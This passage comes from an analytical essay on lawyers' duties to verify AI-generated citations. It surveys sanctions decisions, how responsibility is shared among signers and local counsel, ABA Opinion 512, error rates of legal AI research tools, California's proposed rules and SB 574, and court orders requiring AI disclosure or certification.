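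He had good reason not to assume it. According to *Lazy and Sanctioned* (Langham, 2025), in March 2025 an opposing lawyer had pointed out errors from Watson's unverified AI use in another case. All three lawyers at the firm then took an ethics course on AI, and the firm banned outside AI tools. The judge found that Watson had broken the policy from the start. After the court ordered the firm to explain itself, the firm's lawyers reviewed their filings and found ten cases with unverified or inaccurate citations.

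The third lawyer, Louis Watson, had not drafted, reviewed or signed the memorandum, but he had authority over the associate and knew her history. In December 2025 the judge disqualified all three from the case. She decided a fine would not deter them and ordered them to audit every substantive filing Jane Watson had signed. Each lawyer had to swear to the result.

Norris would probably be responsible under any theory of the duty. He signed, so Rule 11 applies, and he had been warned, so even a lenient reading of "reasonable efforts" would have required him to open a few of her cases. Louis Watson's position is closer to Webb's, except that Webb had not been warned, which makes *Hill* the more demanding decision for supervisors.

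### Local counsel

A lawyer from another state can usually appear in a federal court for a single case if a member of that court's bar joins as local counsel. In *Lifetime Well*, a federal case in Philadelphia, New York lawyer Yen-Yi Anderson defended an online retailer with Jeffrey Goldin as local counsel. Goldin had sworn to the court that he would remain responsible for Anderson's conduct and filings. Anderson's office wrote a motion to dismiss, both lawyers signed it, and Goldin filed it without reading the cases it cited. At least eight of the citations were defective.

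Anderson argued in her defence that a new law clerk had used AI without her knowledge. She had asked the clerk to "double confirm" the citations, and the clerk assured her that this was done. Kearney did not accept this as a reasonable inquiry, since Anderson had not looked at the cases herself. The opposing side pointed out one invented quotation, and on the same day her office caught the clerk using AI in two other cases. Anderson made things worse by filing a reply a week later without rechecking the motion. After the judge intervened, her office ran the clerk's explanations through AI detectors, but she did not identify any point at which she had read the authorities.

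Kearney found that both lawyers had violated Rule 11. He ordered Anderson to pay $4,000 to a legal charity from her own funds and criticised her for firing the clerk instead of training her own staff and correcting the motion. He told Goldin that local counsel "is not a rubber stamp" but did not fine him. Goldin had to send the decision to a Philadelphia lawyers' association as a lesson for its members.

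Goldin had accepted responsibility, taken a course and made a new agreement with Anderson's firm. The firm must now send him each filing at least 48 hours before the deadline, with copies of all the authorities, and he will review them and certify that he has. Kang could not find this kind of personal procedure in Webb's declarations. The 48 hours also give Goldin time to refuse a filing, which is hard for a lawyer who receives the draft an hour before the deadline.

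A Delaware federal magistrate judge reached a similar result. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the judge found three lawyers in violation of the conduct rules and imposed $3,000 sanctions on two of them. The local counsel, who was not sanctioned, had said that he received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. Leniency for admitting fault encourages lawyers to correct mistakes quickly, but leniency for receiving a draft late would be harder to defend because it gives local counsel a reason not to ask for drafts earlier.

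Local counsel fared worse in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi found invented cases in both sides' filings. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer had drafted with AI, and the result carried the electronic signature of a local lawyer who had not read it. The judge held that all four lawyers had violated Rule 11 but that the drafters bore "a higher degree of responsibility", and disqualified all four. Law360's *All Attys In Miss. Suit DQd For Back-To-Back-To-Back AI Flubs* reports fines of $1,000 for each local lawyer and $2,500 and $3,500 for the drafters.

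Kearney's opinion describes two more cases in which judges fined drafters and non-drafters separately. Comparing them with the cases above and *Versant* shows how differently judges treat lawyers who had the same duty to check.

| Case | Lawyers responsible for the draft | Lawyers who did not draft |
|---|---|---|
| *Versant* | $1,000 | $500 (local counsel) |
| *Wadsworth v. Walmart* | $3,000 and removal from the case | $1,000 each (two supervisors) |
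| *Withers* | $2,500 and $3,500 | $1,000 each (local counsel) |
| *Lifetime Well* | $4,000 | No fine (local counsel) |
| *Hill* | No fine | $1,001 (supervisor who did not sign) |
| *N.Z. v. Fenix* | $3,000 | $10,000 (co-counsel who signed) |

Non-drafters paid less than drafters in the first four cases and more in the last two. In *Fenix*, the signing firm normally proofread contributions from other firms but skipped this because it had a long and close relationship with the drafter. Webb had also trusted someone he knew well. The table has too few cases to establish a pattern, but judges who call the duty absolute clearly do not penalize everyone equally for breaching it.

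### The dispute in *Douglas v. Deutsche Bank*

Judges disagree openly about whether every lawyer named on a brief must check it. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals took up the question in September 2026, after it found four nonexistent cases in a brief for Deutsche Bank, whose opponent, Barry Douglas, was representing himself. *AI Hallucinations Prompt D.C. Court of Appeals to Review Sanctions Rules* (KJ, 2026) quotes the explanation of Loishirl Hall, who drafted the brief, her first in an appeal. She had used Google's AI search tool to find cases and had not verified them.

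Two other lawyers from her firm were named on the brief. ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.'s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations* reports that the firm did not tell the court what either of them had reviewed. The firm wanted to keep the brief on file with the fake citations blacked out. The judges refused, struck the whole brief and referred the matter to the disciplinary authorities, without deciding whether anyone had broken an ethics rule. They wrote that every attorney who signed the brief "bears some responsibility". They also quoted with approval the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, which had said that a competent lawyer must read the legal authorities cited in a brief he signs.

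The strict view that every name must check can be written as an argument:

1. A lawyer whose name is on a brief vouches to the court for what it says.
2. Nobody can vouch for a citation without reading the authority.
3. Another person's reading does not discharge the duty.
4. So every lawyer named on a brief must read every authority in it.

Judge Stephen Glickman joined the court's decision but wrote separately to reject the conclusion. Reason's *Lawyers' Responsibility for Hallucinations in Briefs That They Sign* (2026) reprints much of the concurrence. Glickman disputes the first premise, but not that somebody must read each authority. He argues that names appear on briefs for different reasons. On each criminal appeal brief, the U.S. Attorney's Office lists the author, the trial prosecutors, the head of the appellate section and the U.S. Attorney. The trial prosecutors play no part in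 drafting the legal arguments, and the two chiefs oversee far too many briefs to check them all.

He also rejects the third premise for briefs that name several lawyers, arguing that they can share the work of guarding against fake citations. If a firm divides a brief among several associates, each should check the citations in their own section and need not recheck the others'. He says supervisors should ban drafting from scratch with AI, train their lawyers, adopt a policy and require lawyers to confirm that they have followed it. Supervisors may have to answer for errors if they have neglected training and oversight. A trained paralegal can give the citations a second look, but he considers "triple and quadruple checking" by other lawyers burdensome and wasteful.

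The cases quoted for the strict view support it less than they seem to. Glickman points out that the brief in the Ninth Circuit case had only one signer. *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California decision that Kang quotes in *Hill*, forbids any citation that "the attorney responsible for submitting the pleading" has not personally read. That phrase refers to one attorney, and the court did not say that everyone listed below the signature must also read the citations.

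The disagreement is therefore mostly about what a court can infer from a lawyer's name on a filing. A judge cannot tell from a signature block which lawyers wrote the brief and which are listed out of courtesy. In *Mattox*, an Oklahoma case, the judge complained that local counsel's name had given the filings a legitimacy they did not deserve. Federal appeals judges have split over a related point. In *Lake v. Gates* (2025), a Ninth Circuit majority held that Rule 11 allowed sanctions against a lawyer listed as "of counsel" who had contributed only a discrete part. Judge Bumatay replied that the rule's text permits different levels of accountability, and that courts should not discourage specialists from helping with a case.

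The law professor Eugene Volokh, who published the extracts in Reason, finds Glickman's position sound but, according to ComplexDiscovery, warns that other judges may disagree. The position also has a practical weakness because it relies on the principal drafter, and in *Hill*, *Billups*, *Withers* and *Douglas* the lawyer who drafted with AI was the first to fail. The proposed ban might not have helped in *Douglas*. Hall's firm told the court that it already barred staff from drafting legal documents with AI, but Hall said she had used AI to find cases.

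### A brief with five names

Suppose two associates each draft half of a brief, a partner signs it, the practice group head's name is listed below the partner's, and local counsel files it. If all five read every authority, Glickman is right about the waste. If each reader independently finds 90% of the bad citations (the catch rate), then out of every 100, the first reader finds 90, the second finds nine of the remaining ten, and the other three together find at most one.

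But five lawyers who share a duty will not all perform it. In an invented example, one designated checker reads 95% of briefs and catches 90% of the bad citations in them, so 14.5% of all bad citations get through. Five equally accurate lawyers who each read only 40% of briefs would each catch 36% of the bad citations, so all five would miss a given one with probability 0.64⁵, or about 11%. Shared responsibility can therefore catch more errors even if most of the lawyers skip most briefs, but the single checker does better if each of the five reads less than about 36% of them.

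The least realistic assumption in this calculation is that the five lawyers decide independently whether to read each brief. A tight deadline or a shared belief that the drafter is reliable would affect all of them. If such a cause stops everyone from reading one brief in five, about 20% of bad citations get through however careful the lawyers are with the other briefs, and the single checker would do better.

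Court records contain many examples of errors that got through even though more than one person was responsible for the work. In *Withers*, two lawyers on each side put their names on the filings, and none of them checked the authorities. In *Smith v. Athena Construction Group, Inc* (2025), a judge in Washington ordered all four of one party's lawyers to explain a brief whose nine case citations were all bad. A later order lists four cases cited for a false proposition, four with fabricated quotations, and one that did not exist. In California, Floyd and his paralegal each relied on the other. In Skitka's flight simulations, too, adding a second person did not significantly reduce errors.

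Cases like these make the problem look more common than it is, because judges don't write about drafts that local counsel read and sent back. The cases show that a filing can go unchecked even with several lawyers' names on it, but not how often that happens.

Under the same invented numbers, a firm could also use this effort better. Five lawyers who each read 40% of the time give each brief two readings on average. If two designated people each independently read 95% of briefs, each misses a bad citation 14.5% of the time, and both miss it only about 2% of the time (0.145²). For the brief with five names, the associates could read each other's halves, so that each authority gets a reader who did not choose it. The partner would check that they had, and local counsel would insist on receiving the brief in time to review it himself.

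This arrangement fits Glickman's view of who does the work and is compatible with the panel's statement that every signer bears some responsibility. A court can hold all five lawyers accountable when nobody has read the cases, without requiring all five to read them every time. That gives the partner and the practice head a reason to find out before filing who is reading the cases. If everyone had to check everything, they would have more reason to claim they had read cases they hadn't, since few of them could comply.

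### Lawyers who practise alone

A lawyer without colleagues cannot divide the work this way, because she is the drafter, signer and supervisor. Rule 5.1 adds little, since she has no other lawyer to supervise, but Rule 5.3 still applies if she employs a paralegal. She still owes the full duties of competence and reasonable inquiry. The dispute over multiple names on a brief does not affect her, because Glickman and the Ninth Circuit would both require the only lawyer on the brief to read the cases.

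Kathleen Wilson, the out-of-state lawyer for the plaintiff in *Withers*, practised alone in Louisiana. She could not assume that a colleague had checked her work, but this did not make her more careful, as it ought to have. She had no policy on AI and had been using a drafting program called First Drafts for about six months. She told the judge that she had not known what a hallucinated case was. The judge did not believe her and found that she had acted in bad faith.

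Wilson had to explain her fake citations to a judge at a hearing in January 2026. By March she knew about the risk and knew that she alone was responsible for her drafts, but she still filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes. That court sanctioned her in April.

In *Withers*, she did have one possible second reader, her local counsel, Shauncey Ridgeway. After the judge's order, Ridgeway arranged a review of every citation in the plaintiff's filings since the case had reached Mississippi. The review found more misrepresentations of law and a fake quotation, which a similar review before filing would probably have caught.

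Most sole practitioners have no local counsel on their ordinary cases, so if they don't read the important authorities themselves, the first person to read them will be their opponent or the judge. A paralegal can find and print these authorities, but under *Del Biaggio* a California lawyer must still read them herself.

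## Saying what must be checked

A sole practitioner who reads every authority herself, as *Del Biaggio* demands, still has to know what to check. Checking a citation can mean confirming that the source exists, that a quotation from it is exact, that it supports the claim in the brief, that it is still good law, or that the facts stated alongside it match the record (the documents and testimony in the case). A rule that only requires lawyers to "verify" leaves them to choose among these checks, and confirming that a source exists takes far less time than confirming that it supports the claim.

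### Five checks on one citation

Suppose a shopkeeper sues her landlord after a leaking pipe ruins her stock. Her lawyer's AI assistant writes that a landlord who leaves a reported leak unrepaired for 30 days must pay for the tenant's damaged goods. It cites *Orton v. Vale Properties* and quotes the court as finding the landlord "liable for the whole of the lost stock". The case is imaginary, but suppose for this example that it appears in the law reports.

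The lawyer enters the volume and page number in a legal database and *Orton* comes up, so the source exists. She searches the opinion for the quoted words and finds them, so the quotation is exact. Both checks take a minute or two. Then she reads the paragraphs before the quotation. The landlord in *Orton* had promised in the lease to repair any leak within 30 days, and the court held him to it. Her client's lease contains no such promise. The citation fails the third check because *Orton* does not create a 30-day duty for landlords in general.

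Even if the client's lease did contain the promise, a higher court might have overruled *Orton* since. Lawyers check for this with a citator, a service that lists later decisions mentioning a case and flags those that reject it. Somebody still has to read a flagged decision to see whether it rejects the relevant point. Lawyers also have to check the facts separately. If the brief says that the tenant reported the leak on 3 March, but her email is dated 30 March, no legal database will reveal the mistake. ComplexDiscovery quotes Jackie Schafer, whose company Clearbrief sells checking software, warning that AI makes up facts as well as law.

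A real rule can fail the third check too. *Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline for an appeal is 30 days. Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A) sets a 30-day limit for ordinary civil cases, but Rule 4(a)(1)(B) allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. An AI assistant that answered "30 days" would be citing a real rule on the right subject, but anyone who believed it on day 40 would give up an appeal they still had time to file.

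Taranukhin and Shwartz break the question of whether a source supports a claim into smaller checks, such as whether the passage comes from the court's decision or a dissent, whether the ruling binds the court in question, and whether it concerns the same stage of a case. They tried out their labels on 42 pairs of a claim and a source, taken from 18 short answers they had written themselves. Sources often supported only a narrower claim than the answer made. Taranukhin and Shwartz had designed the questions to expose such failures, so the exercise shows that a grader can tell the checks apart, but not how often real tools fail each one.

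Court decisions give a rough idea of how much a reviewer would miss by checking only that cited cases exist. Ham (2026), in *When AI gets lawyers in trouble*, reviewed the 806 decisions that Charlotin's database held in mid-January 2026. He counted 611 with fabricated content, 222 with false quotations and 336 with misrepresented holdings, with many decisions in more than one group. That leaves 195 decisions, or 24%, without fabricated content. If the labels are right, looking up the cited cases would have revealed no problem in those filings. This is why Judge Glickman warned in *Douglas* that real but inaccurate citations may prove the more dangerous kind.

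### The ABA's sliding scale

In July 2024 the ABA published Formal Opinion 512, which interprets the Model Rules but does not by itself bind lawyers. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must verify depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise many contracts, for instance, may not have to read them all if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives her a reasonable basis for relying on it.

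Opinion 512 is stricter about court filings. Before submitting AI-assisted work to a court, lawyers must review its analysis and citations and correct any errors, including a failure to cite controlling authority. So the opinion does not excuse a lawyer who cites a case in a filing without reading it because a good tool found it. But someone writing a law firm's policy from the opinion could easily copy the allowance for legal tools and leave out the stricter rule for court filings.

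### Error rates of specialist research tools

The allowance assumes that specialist tools are more reliable. Varun Magesh and five co-authors tested three of them in 2024 and published the results in 2025 as *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered their plan in advance, asked each tool more than 200 legal questions, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it, even if every case it cited was real.

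Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions accurately and hallucinated on about 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 41% to 42% and hallucinated on about a third, according to ComplexDiscovery. Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI but gave many more incomplete answers. GPT-4, a general-purpose model included for comparison, hallucinated on 43%. The legal tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but a lawyer who relied on one without checking would still have been misled often.

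Two courts have since attached these figures to the wrong products. In *Malkeet Lnu v. Blanche*, decided in June 2026, the Ninth Circuit gave Westlaw the 17% and Lexis the 33%. Judge Glickman repeated the mistake in *Douglas* when he quoted the Ninth Circuit. The study exists and contains both numbers, so the judges' citation would pass the first check, but it would fail the third. A clerk would have had to check the study itself to find the error, because Glickman's quotation matches the Ninth Circuit's opinion exactly.

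The 2024 rates are now too old to guide the choice of a product. Newer versions may well be better, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson measured a rise in ChatGPT's false citations after mid-2024, which is a reason not to assume so. Evidence on specialist tools since 2024 comes mostly from single cases such as *Hill*, and one letter drafted with CoCounsel is not enough to estimate an error rate.

A lawyer could reasonably argue for checking specialist tools more lightly. Lawyers have limited time, and a tool that searches real cases should invent fewer cases. A lawyer who checks every output equally may spend an hour confirming that cases exist and have no time left to read the important ones. Many of these tools also link each statement to a source, which makes checking quicker.

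But this argument mostly concerns the existence check, and skipping that check saves little time, because a lawyer who opens a case to see whether it supports her sentence also learns that it exists. To skip the support check, she would need evidence that the tool rarely misdescribes real cases, and the 2024 results suggest the opposite for the products of that time.

Her own experience may not be good evidence either. A lawyer who never opens the sources won't see the tool's mistakes. Even if she does open them, a tool that errs on 17% of questions will get ten in a row right about 16% of the time (0.83¹⁰), assuming the errors are independent. Vendors also encourage trust, as Webb's vendor did in *Hill*, with sales claims that Ham considers dubious.

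The sliding scale therefore suits the contract summaries better than it suits a brief. A lawyer can measure the error rate in a sample of the summaries and decide whether the client can tolerate it, but a court will not accept a false citation in a brief even if the other 30 are correct.

### Personal reading under *Noland*

In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, decided in September 2025, a California appeals court wrote that no filing should contain a citation that the responsible attorney has not "personally read and verified", whether it came from AI or any other source. The court fined the plaintiff's lawyer $10,000 and referred him to the State Bar.

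The errors in the brief show why the court asked lawyers to read the cases they cite. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an analysis for California legislators, 21 of the brief's 23 quotations were fabricated. Ham quotes the court as saying that many of the cited cases did not discuss the topics for which the lawyer cited them, and that "a few" did not exist at all. Looking up the case names would have caught only those few, while comparing the quotations with the opinions would have caught nearly all the other errors.

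The court was also not persuaded by the suggestion that real decisions supported the same legal points. A reviewer who knows the field well might approve a sentence because it states the law correctly, but under *Noland* the cited case must also support it.

In *Noland*, the court did not say whether a lawyer must read a 60-page opinion from start to finish or only the cited pages and enough around them to understand the point. Checking a brief with 40 authorities could take days if the lawyer must read every opinion in full. Reading only the cited pages and their context is more practical and would still have exposed the errors in *Noland* and *Orton*. The court's warning also covers only citations, so it would not help with the wrong date on the tenant's email.

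### California's proposed conduct rules

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider writing its guidance on AI into the state's conduct rules. The first draft, in the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), added a comment to the rule on competence. The comment would require a lawyer using technology to "independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". Bob Ambrogi of the legal technology site LawNext (2026) called this a strict standard and noted that it made no exception for routine tasks.

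Read literally, "any output" includes the subject line an AI assistant suggests for an email to a client. No lawyer would verify that the way she verifies a case. People who have to ignore a rule several times a day on trivial matters may stop consulting it on serious ones.

After public comment, the State Bar of California published a second draft in June 2026. It requires lawyers to exercise professional judgment about "all aspects" of their use of technology, including what they enter into it. The comment on competence now mentions verification only for cited legal authorities, but it applies that duty to letters and advice as well as court papers.

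Bloomberg Law's *California Bar Revises AI Ethics Proposals After Public Feedback* (2026) described the new competence requirements as broader. They do cover more of the work, but they require less checking of outputs other than citations. Suppose an AI assistant summarises a witness's testimony. Under the first draft, the lawyer would have had to verify the summary, presumably against the transcript, while the second would let her read it, find it plausible, and say that she had exercised her judgment.

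A separate comment, on the rule about candour to the court, did not change between the two drafts. It requires lawyers to verify the "accuracy and existence" of cited authorities before filing and to ensure that none is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". These requirements cover the existence check and most of the support check, and *Orton* would fail them because it was taken out of context. The comment does not mention overruled decisions, but LawNext notes that the existing rule forbids lawyers from knowingly citing them.

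In *Supplemental Public Comment on COPRAC's June 2026 Modified AI Rule Proposals*, Morris (2026), a Los Angeles lawyer, objected to the phrase "all aspects" in the proposed review duty. Some AI systems search several databases, sort documents and revise their own drafts before a lawyer sees anything. Read literally, the phrase could require the lawyer to reconstruct steps that nobody can inspect. Morris proposed limiting the duty to material aspects and scaling the review to the task's importance, the system's autonomy, the traceability of its sources and the likely harm from an error.

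This is close to Opinion 512, but Morris kept the fixed duty to verify cited authorities and applied the scale to everything else. He also pointed out that an AI assistant can write accurate text and still leave out the document that decides the case. Checking citations would not reveal that omission, so a rule needs general language about judgment as well as a list of checks.

The wording of California's AI amendments is not final. The State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists another comment round, open until 12 January 2027, and the state's Supreme Court makes the final decision on the conduct rules. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers' Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), approved on 31 October, has one guideline on verifying AI-assisted work and another on accuracy in court submissions.

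### What SB 574 requires

California's legislature has passed its own rule, Senate Bill 574, which the governor signed on 30 September 2026. It will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed this year. GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reprints the final text, which contains two duties to verify.

The first duty applies to lawyers who use generative AI in their practice. They must take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of its outputs, including all case and statutory citations, and to correct errors in any output they use. They must also tell the court when they have used generative AI for a document they submit. The second duty covers citations from any source. No court filing may contain citations that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified".

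The second provision began much closer to *Noland*. The version before the Assembly committee in July required the responsible attorney to have "personally read and verified" each citation. The committee expected an amendment that would have let the filing lawyer certify that they or a lawyer they supervised had read every cited case. The successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that legislators later deleted "read and" and changed "the attorney" to "an attorney".

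The second change was probably meant to let one responsible lawyer do the checking, as Judge Glickman would prefer, but the sentence's wording does not quite achieve this. If two lawyers are responsible for a brief and only one has verified a citation, the brief still contains a citation that "an attorney responsible" has not verified. A strict judge could conclude that both had to verify it.

Deleting "read" is the greater loss. The statute does not define "verified", so a lawyer could argue that she personally verified *Orton* when she typed in the citation and saw the case name appear. She would find it harder to argue that she met the first duty, which concerns accuracy, but that duty requires only reasonable steps. *Noland* is still a published decision, and a judge may well use it to interpret the new wording.

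The citation provision also has gaps. It amends California's counterpart to Rule 11, which exempts discovery motions, so it might not cover a letter like the one in *Hill* if filed in state court. It also refers only to attorneys, although most entries in Charlotin's database involve people without an attorney.

### Which wording tells a reviewer what to do

A useful test of each standard is to imagine a tired lawyer who wants to comply with as little effort as possible.

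| Standard | What the lawyer must do | How she might comply with a glance |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion 512 | Review as much as the tool and task require | Decide that the tool is reliable |
| *Noland* | Read and verify every cited authority | Skim the opinion |
| California, first draft on competence | Review and verify any output | Skim everything, since there is so much of it |
| California, second draft on competence | Exercise professional judgment | Read the AI's draft and find it plausible |
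| California, comment on candour | Ensure that no authority is fabricated, misstated or out of context | Difficult without opening the source |
| SB 574, court filings | Personally verify each citation | See the case name appear in a database |

*Noland* and the comment on candour best specify what must be checked, for different reasons. *Noland* names an action, reading, and a lawyer knows whether she has done it. The comment names the errors to look for, which matters because a person can read a case for its general subject and miss that the decision depended on a promise in a lease. A rule combining them would require a lawyer to open each authority at the cited page, compare any quotation word for word, find the passage that supports the sentence in the brief, and run the case through a citator. For each factual statement, she would have to open the document in the record that proves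 it.

Requiring reviewers to find the supporting passage does the most to prevent rubber-stamp review. Suppose a brief cites *Orton* for a 30-day duty on landlords that the case does not impose. A lawyer who has to mark the lines that impose the duty will find none and will have to change the brief. If she only has to confirm that she verified *Orton*, she can do so after seeing its name on the screen.

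More precise wording cannot give a reviewer legal knowledge she lacks, just as a bonus could not give Beck and colleagues' participants knowledge they lacked. A new associate might mark a passage in *Orton* in good faith because she does not realise how much the lease mattered. But a partner can find her mistake in a minute or two by reading the marked lines, which he could not do from a note that she had "exercised professional judgment".

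## Requiring proof that the check was done

A marked passage in *Orton* gives the partner something to inspect, but courts usually require less. A court can rely on the lawyer's ordinary signature or make her disclose that she used AI. It can demand a certification, a signed statement that somebody has done a required check. It can also order her to keep records of her prompts and research, or require links to or copies of each source she cites. These options are listed roughly in order of how much evidence they leave, from least to most.

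### The ordinary signature in Florida and Texas

In *LNU v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit sanctioned two lawyers over briefs that cited nonexistent cases. It explained that lawyers break the rules when they sign and file such a document, not when they research and draft it. Signing adds no work for an honest lawyer, who has to sign anyway, but a careless lawyer can sign just as quickly. The court can therefore use the signature to identify whom to ask about a citation such as *Orton*, but not to determine whether she ever opened the case.

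In *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* (2026), case SC2026-0673, Florida's Supreme Court expanded what every signer of a document represents to the court, without requiring the signer to add anything to the document. Signers already represented that they had read the document, that it had good grounds "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief", and that they were not filing it for delay. Since 15 June 2026, they also represent that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited". The rule covers people without lawyers too, and a judge can respond to a breach with anything from a reprimand to dismissal of the case.

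The new clause omits the words about knowledge and belief. On a plain reading, a lawyer who honestly and reasonably believed a fake case was real has still made a false representation. That makes the rule easier to enforce, because the judge only has to look up the case, not work out how hard the lawyer tried. It also exposes careful lawyers to sanctions for a mistyped page number, though judges don't have to impose them. But lawyers sign just as they did before, so one who never reads amendments to procedural rules will not know that her signature now certifies more than it did in May.

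"Accurately cited" is also unclear. It could mean that the name, volume and page are right, in which case the *Orton* citation passes, or that the case supports the sentence it is cited for, in which case it fails. Texas has proposed clearer wording. Demir reports that signers would represent that their citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated, which nobody can honestly say about a holding without knowing what the court held. A comment published by the Texas Judicial Branch with the rewritten Rule 13 says that verification matters whether or not anyone used AI. New York's new Part 161, as the NY Daily Record (2026) summarises it, requires lawyers and parties who use AI to understand its limits and keep fictitious authorities out of their submissions.

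On the day it changed its rule, the Supreme Court of Florida also barred the state's other courts from imposing their own requirements to disclose AI use or certify accuracy. Several judicial circuits had such requirements. The justices thought the circuits' motives were reasonable, but that the differing rules were hard on people who file in more than one place. Their order does not mention links to authorities or copies of them, so a Florida judge may still be able to require those.

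### Disclosing that AI was used

Canada's Federal Court has run the clearest test of disclosure. In late 2023 it told everyone who files documents prepared for litigation to declare any AI-generated content. Sookman's *Federal Court issues notice requiring disclosure of use of generative AI* gives the wording of the declaration: "Artificial intelligence (AI) was used to generate content in this document." Chief Justice Paul Crampton explained that an opponent who saw the declaration would look at each citation more carefully.

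Almost nobody complied. Crampton said that "only three or four" of nearly 28,000 filings in 2024 carried the declaration, according to CBA National's *If you're going to be using AI, we want to know*. If one filing in a hundred had contained AI text, the court should have received about 280 declarations. He also told Law360 Canada, for *CJ Crampton says Federal Court ‘won’t hesitate’ to impose costs on lawyers*, that when speakers at conferences ask who uses AI, more than half the room raises a hand. The gap between that share and the share of filings with a declaration is enormous, although the conference audiences are not a survey of people who file in his court.

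Fear of a sceptical judge does not seem to fully explain why people fail to declare their AI use. In May 2024 the Federal Court of Canada promised not to hold a declaration against anyone, and compliance stayed close to zero, as Law360 Canada reported in *Fed. Ct. judges take to YouTube to address bar’s & litigants’ non-disclosure*. Ignorance of the rule can't explain every case either. In one decision the court described a party who had learned of the rule from an earlier ruling and admitted using AI, but still filed no declaration.

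Honest lawyers had reasons to dislike the disclosure rule. According to Law360's *Federal Court mandates AI usage disclosure*, the Canadian Bar Association had warned that compulsory disclosure could endanger the confidentiality of lawyers' work and prejudice judges against the filing. A lawyer who has read every case also has to attach the same sentence as one who has read none. A careless lawyer can comply by adding the sentence and leave the checking to her opponent, or she can omit it and hope nobody notices.

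A court that requires disclosure also has to define AI. Judge Kang, who later decided *Hill*, tried to do this in the *Standing Order for Civil Cases Before Magistrate Judge Peter H. Kang* (2023). Lawyers must label any filing that an AI tool helped to draft, but the order exempts traditional research and word-processing software and names Westlaw and Microsoft Word as examples. Two years later, the lawyer in *Hill* got her nonexistent case from an AI tool sold by Westlaw. She could have argued that her letter did not need the label, although the order also expressly forbids hallucinated citations.

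### Certifying that somebody checked

American judges began to demand certificates within days of the first news reports about *Mata*. Judge Brantley Starr of Texas told lawyers entering a case to certify that they would either draft their future briefs without generative AI or have a human check its output against print reporters or a traditional database.

Later orders varied in what they required. EDRM's *Judicial Orders*, a list kept by an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence, records that Judge Kato Crews of Colorado required a certificate in every case, even when nobody had used AI. The Western District of North Carolina required a certificate with each brief, confirming that AI had not helped to prepare it, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports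 that, under Judge José Arteaga's order in Pennsylvania, lawyers must identify the AI-generated portions of a filing, name the tool, and certify that they have checked every citation for accuracy.

In late 2023, the Fifth Circuit proposed a certificate on AI use for all its cases. The draft, which The Texas Lawbook printed, let a lawyer certify either that no generative AI had been used or that all generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human". The wording did not require that human to open a source, or even to be a lawyer, so a paralegal could have read the brief, found it sensible and approved it. Lawyers whose clerks used AI without telling them would have certified in good faith that none had been used, and nobody would have certified a check. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called the proposal largely redundant and predicted side disputes over compliance.

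The court dropped its proposal to require the certificate in June 2024, but it could still punish lawyers without one. In February 2026, it disciplined a lawyer over hallucinated cases in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions that opinion because it names a fake case from *Mata*.

### Whether a certificate adds anything

The best-known argument against these orders comes from Maura Grossman, Paul Grimm and Daniel Brown, who set it out in *Do We Really Need GenAI Standing Orders* (2023). It runs roughly as follows:

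1. Rule 11 and the conduct rules already require lawyers to check what they file, whatever tool they used.
2. A certificate therefore creates no new duty, and judges can already punish the same conduct without it.
3. Certificates do create costs, because judges define AI differently and the paperwork discourages people from using helpful tools.
4. Courts should therefore rely on the existing rules, or adopt any new ones uniformly and after public comment.

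Events have supported the third step. Florida's justices complained of a patchwork in 2026, and Law360 reports that Judge Gabriel Fuentes of Illinois withdrew his order after about a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome. In Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*, Grossman gave the example of Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who requires the lead trial lawyer to verify AI content personally. Grossman said that in big cases, that lawyer is not usually the person who checks the citations.

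The second step is right about the law, but a lawyer who knows a duty in general may still forget it on the evening of a deadline. Having to sign a certificate that she has opened the cases might prompt her to do so, even if the certificate adds nothing to the law. *Rule 11 Is No Match for Generative AI* (2024) also rejects the idea that Rule 11 is enough.

The psychological evidence for this is weaker than many people assume. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar and colleagues reported in *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* that people filled in forms more honestly when they signed at the top instead of the bottom. Government agencies and companies took an interest because moving a signature line costs almost nothing. In 2020 the same five researchers and two others reported that they could not reproduce the effect, including in a direct replication with 1,235 people. The journal retracted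 the original paper in 2021, after other researchers found signs of fabricated data in its field experiment with car insurance customers.

Everyone in those studies signed somewhere, so the failure concerns where the signature goes, not whether a certificate helps. The studies also measured honesty about facts people already knew, whereas a lawyer with an unread brief has to find something out. The evidence closest to her situation is mixed. The word "Verify" on the screen made no significant difference to Skitka's students, while Liu and Wu's physicians did best with a reminder that appeared when they disagreed with the AI. A certificate at the end of every brief looks more like Skitka's prompt, because it appears whether or not anything is wrong.

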